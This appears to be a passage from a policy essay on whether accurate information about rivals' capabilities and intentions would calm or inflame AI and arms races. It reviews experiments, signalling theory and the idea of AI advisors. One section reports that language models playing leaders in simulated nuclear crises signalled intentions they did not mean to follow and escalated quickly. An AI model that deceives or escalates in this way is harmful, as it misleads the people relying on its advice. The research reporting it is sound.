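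In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding suggests that an oversight body keep confidential records of every safety evaluation at AI laboratories, including those the laboratories decided not to publish. Researchers could then compare the published warnings with the withheld ones and measure how misleading the public record is.

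## Experiments with people and with language models

Real rivals usually choose how much to reveal, but in an experiment the researcher can decide at random what each player knows. The drawback is that the players are usually students or paid volunteers competing for small sums.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

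The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

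After every round, each player saw the other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The groups differed only in the maximum risk, and players got ahead or fell behind through their own choices, so the experiment varied neither information nor relative position. It shows how people race when they have all this information about a rival, but it doesn't show how getting the information changes what they do.

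| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A player's average winnings in a nine-round race* | | | |
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, and the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| *What people did* | | | |
| Share of Unsafe choices after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |

One Unsafe choice is enough to take the whole prize from a careful rival, and it adds little risk. This may be why people chose Unsafe so often even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, the comparison they had planned. They added the 10 percent group later, and its members were somewhat more reckless. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

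The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rivals. By one estimate, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time chose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival had chosen it. In an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. In the fullest analysis, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round:

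| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| The player chose Safe and the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| The player chose Unsafe and the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind took more risks after choosing Safe, but fewer after choosing Unsafe. Even the 26 percent figure is barely significant, and it loses significance if first-round choices are left out of the analysis. But reckless players tend to get ahead, which could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to take more risks. A better test would randomly give some players a head start and tell only some pairs about it.

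### Level races and leaderboards

Patent-race experiments measure how hard people work but not how careful they are. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted. The newer *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* gave players complete information and found that tied players worked hardest and followers worked least. This second result fits the idea that a race is most intense when both sides know it is close, but neither experiment compared informed players with uninformed ones.

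Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025) studied how a public leaderboard affects a contest in which players pay for each attempt to improve their entry before a fixed deadline. In theory, the leaderboard can lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning entry, and the results largely supported this. Showing players where they stand can therefore slow a race, though players in this contest could not speed up by taking fewer precautions.

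### Visible and hidden arsenals

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) provides the most direct test of how knowing about a rival's weapons affects behavior. Pairs of Australian students earned money over 12 rounds. In each round, a player could buy a "rocket" for a dollar or pay $1.50 to strike the other player. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier earnings and 90 percent of later ones. If the attacker had fewer, the attacker took these losses instead, and if they had the same number, both players did. Striking never won any of the other player's money.

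In half of the pairs, players could see how many rockets their rival had.

| | Rival's rockets visible | Rival's rockets hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 29 | 29 |
| Pairs in which one player at some point had more rockets | 17 | 16 |
| Pairs in which a player struck a weaker rival | 13 | 0 |
| Pairs in which a player struck an equal rival | 0 | 3 |
| Average spending on rockets per player | $7.22 | $7.60 |

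Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but did not save money. A player who could see that the rival was weaker knew that a strike would succeed, while a player who could not see had to fear destroying both. This is the deterrence by doubt that Saddam Hussein hoped for. (One of the three strikes between equals was a mistake, according to the player who made it.)

Seeing that they were equally armed also kept players at peace, but they went on buying rockets. In 12 of the pairs that could see each other's rockets, both players bought one every round and neither ever attacked.

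In another version, one player began half a rocket ahead and both could see it. Players struck in 21 of 30 pairs, usually when the gap was still half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A large visible lead may calm players, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or perhaps only patient players waited long enough to build one. In a further version with the same head start, players could agree each round on how to divide $7, which was always more than their combined separate earnings. If they agreed, they received their shares of the $7 instead of those earnings. Players in this version struck in only seven of 26 pairs.

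*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used an earlier version of the game, without rockets, to try to separate spite from the fear of spite. It found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. In the rocket game, 82 percent of buyers in the visible and hidden groups said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. However, people may not admit to aggression, and players had a possible motive besides fear. Striking early could save money, even without a direct reward, because a player who struck no longer had to buy rockets.

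### Private costs and broken promises

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, had 70 Harvard students bargain over a prize of 10 points. Player A made a demand, which player B could accept or answer with war. The two were equally strong in the first stage, but A would be stronger in the second. In some games A had to keep its first demand, and in others A could raise it later. Some players knew each other's cost of war, while others knew only their own and were told that their rival's could be anything from 0 to 4.

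| Games that ended in war | Costs public | Costs private |
|---|---|---|
| A had to keep its first demand | 17% | 23% |
| A could raise its demand | 63% | 55% |

The commitment problem had a large effect. Players who could raise their demand after B had accepted did so 93 percent of the time. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) likewise found fewer wars when the rising side could commit itself or when the shift in power was smaller. Communication also reduced wars, although talk alone has no effect in many of the models.

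Quek found no significant effect of private information, but the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Every player's actual cost of war was 2. When A cannot change its demand and does not know B's cost, A's best demand is 6 or 7, and a B with a cost of 2 does at least as well by accepting as by fighting. Rational players would therefore have avoided war whether or not they knew the costs. The experiment also hid the players' costs of war but not their strength, so it did not test mutual optimism.

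### Reading a rival's motives

Kydd later argued that peaceful states can always reassure each other if they begin with a gesture of the right size. Yoder and Haynes tested this idea in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) by assigning 321 people, mostly students, to be benign or hostile. Benign players earned most when both sides cooperated, and hostile players earned most by exploiting a cooperative rival. Each player knew only the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They played two rounds, and the stakes of the first were between a fifth and twice those of the second, so cooperating in it could signal good intentions.

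When the stakes of the first round were lowest, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated in it were benign, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the stakes were highest, nearly 85 percent of cooperators were benign, but many benign players were afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted.

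Even so, when trust began at one third, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at these medium stakes. Under the second-round payoffs, a benign player gained by cooperating as long as the other was more than 50 percent likely to cooperate too. No group learned its rival's type outright, so the experiment cannot show how many of these failures that knowledge would have prevented.

In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) used survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether seeing things from the other side's point of view reduces hostility. The effect depended on what people already believed, and the exercise could make them favour escalation. This makes sense if they already thought the rival was hostile, because they would then imagine hostile plans. Considering a rival's motives is different from having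 accurate information about them. Abbe (2026), in a review of research on Chinese and American judgement, also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks.

Accurate news about their own country's strength might not reassure people either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which feeling that their country was more powerful made people see greater threats. A state that learned it was ahead might therefore feel less safe, a possibility that models of technology races leave out. But the experiments measured people's sense of power, and a precise estimate of a lead might affect them differently.

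### From students to governments

A student who could lose $20 has much less reason for caution than a president who could lose a city. Small stakes may therefore make attacks look more common than they would be between states, but they also remove much of the fear that might cause a real attack. For both reasons, the share of students who attacked is not an estimate of how often states would. The results are more useful for testing assumptions about how people reason. If people attack when they can see that a rival is weaker, even though they gain no money from it, then it is wrong to assume that only greedy players would do so.

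Governments also decide in groups. In an experiment described by Kertzer, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. If cabinets behave the same way, experiments on individuals may overstate how much an accurate report would change a government's mind. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) reports that groups' voting rules affected how much they bluffed and how aggressive they were, so two governments with the same information might act differently because their decision rules differ.

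### Language models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, tried to predict their actions and signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. All three were quick to use nuclear weapons, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

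Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and crises escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. In Fearon's account of war, by contrast, states that can credibly reveal their resolve have a better chance of settling. Credibility may not have caused the escalation, because a model that carries out its threats becomes more believable and also does more damage.

Models showed similar tendencies before 2025. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate conflicts, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers significantly. Newer models have since replaced those Payne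 used, so current ones may behave differently.

Simulations with language models have an advantage over experiments with students and historical cases because a researcher can replay a crisis many times, changing only what one leader knows about the other. But a simulated leader has no population to protect and cannot lose office, and the model may have learned how leaders behave partly from novels and films about nuclear war. Its choices are therefore better evidence about models that might advise a government than about how the government would act.

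The language of the prompt may also affect a model's advice. Payne ran every simulation in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether cultural associations in other languages, such as Japanese, can make models more restrained. If they can, two governments could give the same model the same accurate facts in different languages and receive different advice.

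## Why capabilities are easier to measure than intentions

In 1972 American analysts could count Soviet missile launchers from satellite photographs. That March, President Nixon and his chief arms negotiator, Gerald Smith, were also trying to judge whether the Soviets were serious about a treaty, and one clue they discussed was that the Soviet delegation was drinking less (Bowen, *Getting Your Message Across*, 2021).

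Silos and battleships take months or years to build and are hard to hide. Data centres need large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But a few people can keep a plan to attack secret, lie about it or drop it, and the next government may have a different one. There may not even be a plan to discover, because leaders often have not decided how they would use an advantage they do not yet have.

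Physical traces reveal a rival's current capabilities, but its capabilities in five years also depend on its intentions. The missile-gap forecasts went wrong for this reason.

### Whether a state can ever be sure

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks great powers cannot be confident of each other's intentions, meaning their plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), he explains that even in a democracy only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie about them.

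He also doubts that outsiders can infer intentions from indirect evidence. Historians who have read the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Settling that debate would not reveal what either state planned to do, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Weapons reveal little about intentions, since a great power needs both offensive and defensive arms for its various tasks. Past conduct is a guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances.

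States also mislead each other. An aggressor may act peacefully to put others off their guard, while a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack. Even a state that learned its rival's true plans would not know its future ones. Rosato concludes that the United States and China cannot avoid intense competition if China keeps rising. In a later book, he extends the argument to rivals that supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War.

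Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato on whether great powers can discern intentions. Glaser and Kydd had made arguments that conflict with parts of his reasoning long before. Kydd's spiral model shows how restraint can be evidence of good intentions. Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state in doubt should not assume the worst, because doing so can lead it to needlessly provocative policies. But he accepted, as Rosato later argued, that a state can never rule out that its rival will become greedier, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

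States can act without being certain of a rival's intentions, though Rosato may be right that certainty is impossible. In the earlier example from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful state could cooperate if it put the chance of a hostile rival at no more than one third. Evidence that lowered its estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent would change its behavior, even though it would still be far from confident. Such evidence is useful because greedy and insecure rivals call for different policies, as Glaser points out in *Fear Factor* (2024).

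### What leaders and analysts look at

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study which signs governments use to judge intentions. She covered three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders and intelligence agencies mostly relied on different evidence.

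The agencies judged intentions largely from weapons, partly because it was convenient. Armed forces are large, live in known garrisons and have to train, so an agency can track them for years and give leaders precise-looking figures. But leaders paid more attention to what a rival did, and especially to their own impressions of the people they met.

Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at four summits and came to regard him as almost a friend. By mid-1988, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed, partly because Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. American intelligence estimates, however, treated his foreign policy as a change of tactics until mid-1989. An estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall still warned of a possible unprovoked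 attack on Western Europe.

The agencies had overestimated Soviet forces, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility. Their reasoning was also partly circular, because analysts based their forecasts of what the Soviets would build on assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used those forecasts to judge the same intentions. A precise count of missiles can therefore make a guess about their purpose seem better supported than it is.

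Personal impressions served Reagan well but misled Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the borders of Eastern Europe, largely from what Hitler and other Germans wrote and said in public. But Vansittart already distrusted Germany, and an official who distrusts a rival will look perceptive when that rival is hostile. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, distrusted the Soviet Union just as much, and nothing Gorbachev did changed his mind.

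The British could not predict when war would come by counting weapons. In April 1938 the chiefs of staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They may have been right about the German army, but Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess who judged the rival correctly, so her study cannot show which evidence is most reliable. The British chiefs also had a reason to rely on numbers, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job. All three cases involve democracies watching dictatorships, and the Chinese or Russian government may weigh the evidence differently.

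### Signals that a greedy state could not afford

A state can show that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice that a greedy state would not find worthwhile. Political scientists call this a costly signal, as opposed to cheap talk. Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to either kind of state. A peaceful state that gives up 100,000 troops loses 1, because it is a little less safe. A greedy state loses 3, because it also gives up part of its means of conquest. Both would still gain overall, so this cut would not show which kind a state is.

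| Troops given up | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to a greedy state | Who would do it to win trust worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 | Both |
| 200,000 | 2 | 6 | Only the peaceful state |
| 500,000 | 5 | 15 | Neither |

The smallest cut should convince nobody, since a greedy state would make it too, but the middle one should be convincing. Britain's restraint in building dreadnoughts before 1909 was more like the smallest cut, because Britain was far enough ahead to hold back safely.

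If the peaceful state has a dangerous neighbour, so that losing 100,000 troops lowers its payoff by 3.5 instead of 1, it would give up at most about 114,000. A greedy state in a safer position would give up as many as 133,000 to win the same trust. Because a greedy state might make any cut that the peaceful state would make, the peaceful state has no way to prove that it is peaceful.

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it only wants security. The problem remains even in Jervis's safest world, where defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. All states there have reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives safely only when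 states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

Benign players in the experiment by Yoder and Haynes faced the same difficulty when the stakes were high.

Montgomery's cases include Nikita Khrushchev's cuts to Soviet troop numbers in the second half of the 1950s and again in 1960, made while relying more on nuclear weapons. The cuts were an ambiguous sign of Soviet intentions, because a greedy state might also have wanted to exchange soldiers for missiles. They still carried a risk. Many senior Soviet officers thought Khrushchev had left them with no option but all-out nuclear war, just as the United States was preparing to fight large wars without nuclear weapons.

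Gorbachev gave up more. He accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles in 1987, withdrew from Afghanistan, and announced large reductions in Soviet forces in Eastern Europe in December 1988. These concessions were safe enough to make partly because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds before the December announcement, so the force reductions, the largest of these military concessions, cannot be what first persuaded them. Weinberger acknowledged that the missile treaty was exactly what Reagan had wanted for seven years, but denied that it showed any change in Soviet aims.

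Survey experiments in *Price of Peace* (2020) suggest that Weinberger's reaction is common. Costly signals mostly changed the minds of people who needed the least reassurance, which drove opinions further apart. A signal that would convince an impartial observer can still fail to convince the people a government most needs to reach.

Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and judged that American officials read five correctly, including the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, and misread four, including the cut of 1956. In his view, officials believe a signal when the leader who sends it risks his own position by defying powerful people at home. Leonid Brezhnev, for instance, accepted equal limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1974 over the strenuous objections of the Soviet military. Nine cases are few, and to judge whether the Americans were correct, Bowen had to decide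 what the Soviets intended, which historians disagree about.

### Counting chips and judging models

For AI, the things that are easiest to measure are physical. Outsiders can photograph a data centre and estimate how much power it uses, then work out roughly how many chips it holds. But each further step towards what the developer can do adds uncertainty. Some made-up figures for a data centre that draws 100 megawatts show how quickly it grows:

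| What an outsider has to estimate | Plausible range | Highest estimate so far, as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 to 100,000 | 2 |
| Share of the chips training the new model | A quarter to all | 8 |
| How much the algorithms get out of each chip | Up to a threefold difference | 24 |

The 1979 missile agreement dealt with a milder version of this problem by assuming the worst about the warheads on each missile. A treaty on AI could likewise assume that every chip in a data centre was training the most dangerous model allowed. But it would have no comparable upper limit to assume for algorithms, because developers keep improving them.

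Released AI models are easier to judge because anyone can test them, but estimates of the American lead over China have still varied widely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an error of that size could determine whether two rivals race calmly or recklessly.

A ranking of companies by their released models can go out of date within days because it omits unreleased ones. A ranking made at the end of August 2026 would have left out the model that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem a few days later.

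Rendall and colleagues argue that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. They fear that two states could each expect to win a war because they disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. A secret cyberattack could make this worse if one side entered a confrontation without knowing its systems were already compromised.

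The argument is strongest for military value. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines or intercept all its missiles, while James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. A benchmark score cannot settle that disagreement. Outsiders may also misjudge who controls a model. According to work cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

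Chips and buildings are still easier to measure than intentions. A large data centre is harder to hide than a change of plan, and a government can tell a serious programme from a token one even if its estimates are off by a factor of two. Proving that something does not exist is much harder. A government that has found ten data centres cannot be sure that there is no eleventh, and Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret ones might require tracking much of a country's computing power. An unreleased model can be almost as easy to hide as an intention.

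### How a leading state could show limited aims

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if rivals feared it would be the first to build AI better than people at most mental work. Rivals might attack if they believed that such AI would let the United States threaten their survival. The United States would therefore benefit from proving that it would not use the AI to do so.

Reassuring a rival about a technology that could bring enormous power is harder than reassuring it about tanks, for two reasons. First, the gain from breaking a promise could be so large that a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial later. Second, a state may change once it has that much power, because new people take office or the same people become more ambitious. Even a rival with perfect knowledge of the state's current intentions would still fear what it might do later.

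Patell and Guest use a classification by Kai Quek to compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | The same |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise, at the price of its reputation | Voters may not mind, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
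| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than the gain from cheating |

Sunk costs fail to signal peaceful intentions because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. In the troop-cut example, being trusted was worth 4 to both kinds of state. If it were worth 4 to the peaceful state and 100 to the aggressive one, the aggressive state would accept far greater losses to be trusted.

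Reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely, so the United States could not just wait to get the chips back before attacking. But it might be able to retake them by force, and nobody knows how many chips it would need to place there. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

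Other measures are weaker but could start sooner. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how they intend their AI to behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. The United States could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The defense secretary can currently restrict reports on the most sensitive programmes to a few members of Congress and staff, and the department could end this practice for weapons developed with AI. However, a special rule for such weapons, though meant to reassure rivals, might suggest to them that the weapons were close to completion, much as safety warnings can reveal progress in Ding's model.

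A country could best reassure a rival by building AI that refused to help threaten another country's survival, even when its own government ordered it to. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can easily undo the training. The rival would also have to check that the model had not changed since the last inspection, that no secret model existed, and that the AI had not helped build a successor that was less likely to refuse. Verifying good intentions would therefore require measuring the capabilities that are hardest to measure.

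Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure what AI can do. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that AI could give any country such an advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 6 percent. If the rival would attack at anything above 5 percent, the United States only has to lower the estimated chance of hostile use from 40 percent to about 33 percent. But if the rival became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, its estimate of the danger would rise to 40 percent, and the United States would have to convince it that the chance of hostile use was no more than 5 percent.

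## Which truths well-informed AI advisors would supply

Governments already use AI to study their rivals. By January 2025 the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The article gives no figures for how accurately the virtual leaders predict the real ones' behavior.

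Suppose such tools improve until each rival has an AI advisor that is honest, very well informed and loyal to its own principal (the person, firm or government it serves). The effect on a race would depend on which truths the advisors reported:

| Truth | How cheaply an advisor could learn it | Usual effect | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is large | Cheaply, from released models, chips and buildings | Calms | The laggard still hopes to win, or the leader sees a chance to attack |
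| The gap is small | Cheaply, but with less certainty | Inflames | Luck has a large part in who wins |
| The rival is benign | At great cost, if at all | Calms | Each side would grab whatever a timid rival left |
| The rival is hostile | At great cost, unless the rival announces it | Inflames | Arming in time deters the rival |
| The rival's conduct | Cheaply for big projects, expensively for hidden ones | Calms if the rival is holding back, inflames if it is cheating | Trust is so low that each waits for the other to stop first |
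| The technology's hazard | By research, without spying | Calms | The hazard is smaller than both sides feared |
| The likely winner | Cheaply in a lopsided race, less so in a war | Calms a dispute over terms | The balance of power is about to shift |

These entries are judgements, and they rest on models more than on historical cases.

### The case for pessimism

An advisor would probably learn about rivals' capabilities before their intentions. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) expects AI to make technical spying cheap and widespread, much as anyone can now order satellite photographs that once only spacefaring states could take. But Mulligan thinks some information, including foreign leaders' intentions, could still come only from human sources. Mulligan used to recruit such sources for the CIA and may overrate them, but a plan that exists only in a few people's heads is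 hard for sensors to detect.

If two rivals are close, the truth that is easiest to establish is that the gap is small, and that truth intensifies the race. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November 2026, so an accurate advisor at either company would have reported a small gap.

A principal could refuse to listen to its advisor, but would usually lose by refusing alone. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half of it on average. If only one player has an advisor who knows where it is, that player gets three-quarters and the other a quarter. If both have advisors, each gets half again, but a player who then dismissed theirs would get only a quarter. In a technology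 race, both sides can end up worse off than without advice, because the same knowledge may lead both to take fewer precautions.

This argument applies to close races. If one side is far ahead, the truth that is easiest to obtain is mostly calming, and the same advisors would do some good.

### The case for optimism

Governments have often raced against threats that were smaller than they believed, as Britain did in 1909 and the United States did around 1960. Honest advisors would have lowered the British forecasts of German dreadnoughts and the American forecasts of Soviet missiles. They would also have raised the American forecasts of the later 1960s, which were too low, and that correction would have been less reassuring.

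Advisors on both sides could also agree about how dangerous the technology is. In Ding's model, laboratories reveal their own progress when they publish warnings. If each side's advisor worked out the hazard independently, both sides would know about it without revealing their progress in this way. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, predicts that advisors with reliable, shared methods of finding the truth would identify dangers to humanity's survival and help people coordinate a response.

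AI could also help rivals check on each other. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests systems that monitor compliance with agreements, and tools that let rivals detect specific threats from each other while keeping other information private. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* proposes AI intermediaries secure enough to receive secrets without passing them on. An AI inspector that read everything and reported only whether a state was cheating would avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq, where inspectors could not check for weapons without learning how to attack the regime. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and a rival that hacked it would get all the secrets at once.

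*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that common knowledge of AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but could backfire if what a country learned made it more worried. It describes ways for countries to commit themselves not to misuse AI as more promising.

### How well AI can forecast

Two rivals who believed the same odds could not both be too optimistic about a war. Whether AI advisors could supply such odds depends partly on AI's forecasting skill, which has improved quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament,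 for the first time.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

Principals often need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival would stop if they stopped first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at them than the best superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change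 one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real crisis.

Forecasters have also predicted AI itself poorly. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. One miss proves little, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An advisor with this weakness could measure a rival's current models accurately and still misjudge how capable the rival's models would be in a year.

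Even two excellent forecasters can give different odds if each knows only its own side's secrets. They would have to share some of those secrets to agree.

### Reading intentions

An AI advisor could read every speech, budget and court record a rival produced and compare them with what the rival did next. Vansittart judged Hitler's aims in much the same way.

AI may also get better at telling whether people are lying. Mulligan cites a model by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that used facial movements and gaze to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy, though only in a laboratory. If it worked as well on diplomats, and 20 of every 1,000 statements were lies, it would catch nearly all the lies but also flag about 20 of the 980 true statements, so about half of its alarms would be false. Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only a leader's current intentions, which could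 later change.

### When each side expects to be read

The cases so far assume that when a principal gains an advisor, its rival behaves as before. A rival that knows about the advisor may behave differently, and this can leave the principal worse off even if the advice is perfect.

In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, an advisor that can publicly prove a defender's strength makes the defender worse off on average. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the advisor, the attacker cannot tell which, so it makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. With the advisor, a strong defender's strength is proven, the attacker does not attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. A promise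 to stay silent in either case would prevent this, but nobody would believe it, because the advisor to a strong defender would always have reason to break it.

Even private advice can leave its recipient worse off. In another of their examples, the advisor speaks only to the defender, but the attacker knows the defender will be well informed and changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

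Secrecy would therefore weaken, because advisors would find out more and rivals would draw conclusions from whatever a state refused to show. A strong or peaceful state might respond by revealing more, for example by opening its records. Other states would have more reason to deceive. Mulligan imagines a government that uses AI to fake ten phone calls for every real one of interest to spies. An eavesdropper who could not tell them apart would have only a one in 11 chance of picking a real one.

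Rivals could also use AI to simulate each other's decisions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on AI agents that respond to each other's code, summarises research on this by Kovarik and colleagues. Such simulations can lead to cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but they can also make the parties worse off by enabling new threats. For instance, if a rival's AI advisor works out that a government would give in under pressure, that government can expect more demands.

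Some rivals might consult the same commercial model. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in a large class of contests between an attacker and a defender, knowing the best defence makes the best attack much easier to compute. A model that gives everyone the same advice therefore cannot fully help the defender without also helping the attacker. It can sometimes still help the defender by choosing which facts to publish. In one example, half the possible facts are useful only to the defender and the other half only to the attacker. Publishing all of them leaves the defender's average payoff at 0.5, while publishing only those useful to the defender raises it to 0.75.

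### Secrets for those who commit themselves

A state that wants to prove its strength may still refuse inspectors because they could also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* by adapting Slantchev and Tarar's model of bargaining. In the earlier example, a strong country B had a 0.75 chance of winning a war, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and country A gambled on a low offer. Inspectors would show A that B is strong, but also which of two places is B's weak point. A would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, but if it knew the right place, B would lose, say, 0.3 from the attack.

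| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses inspectors and they fight | 0.15 | 0.65 |
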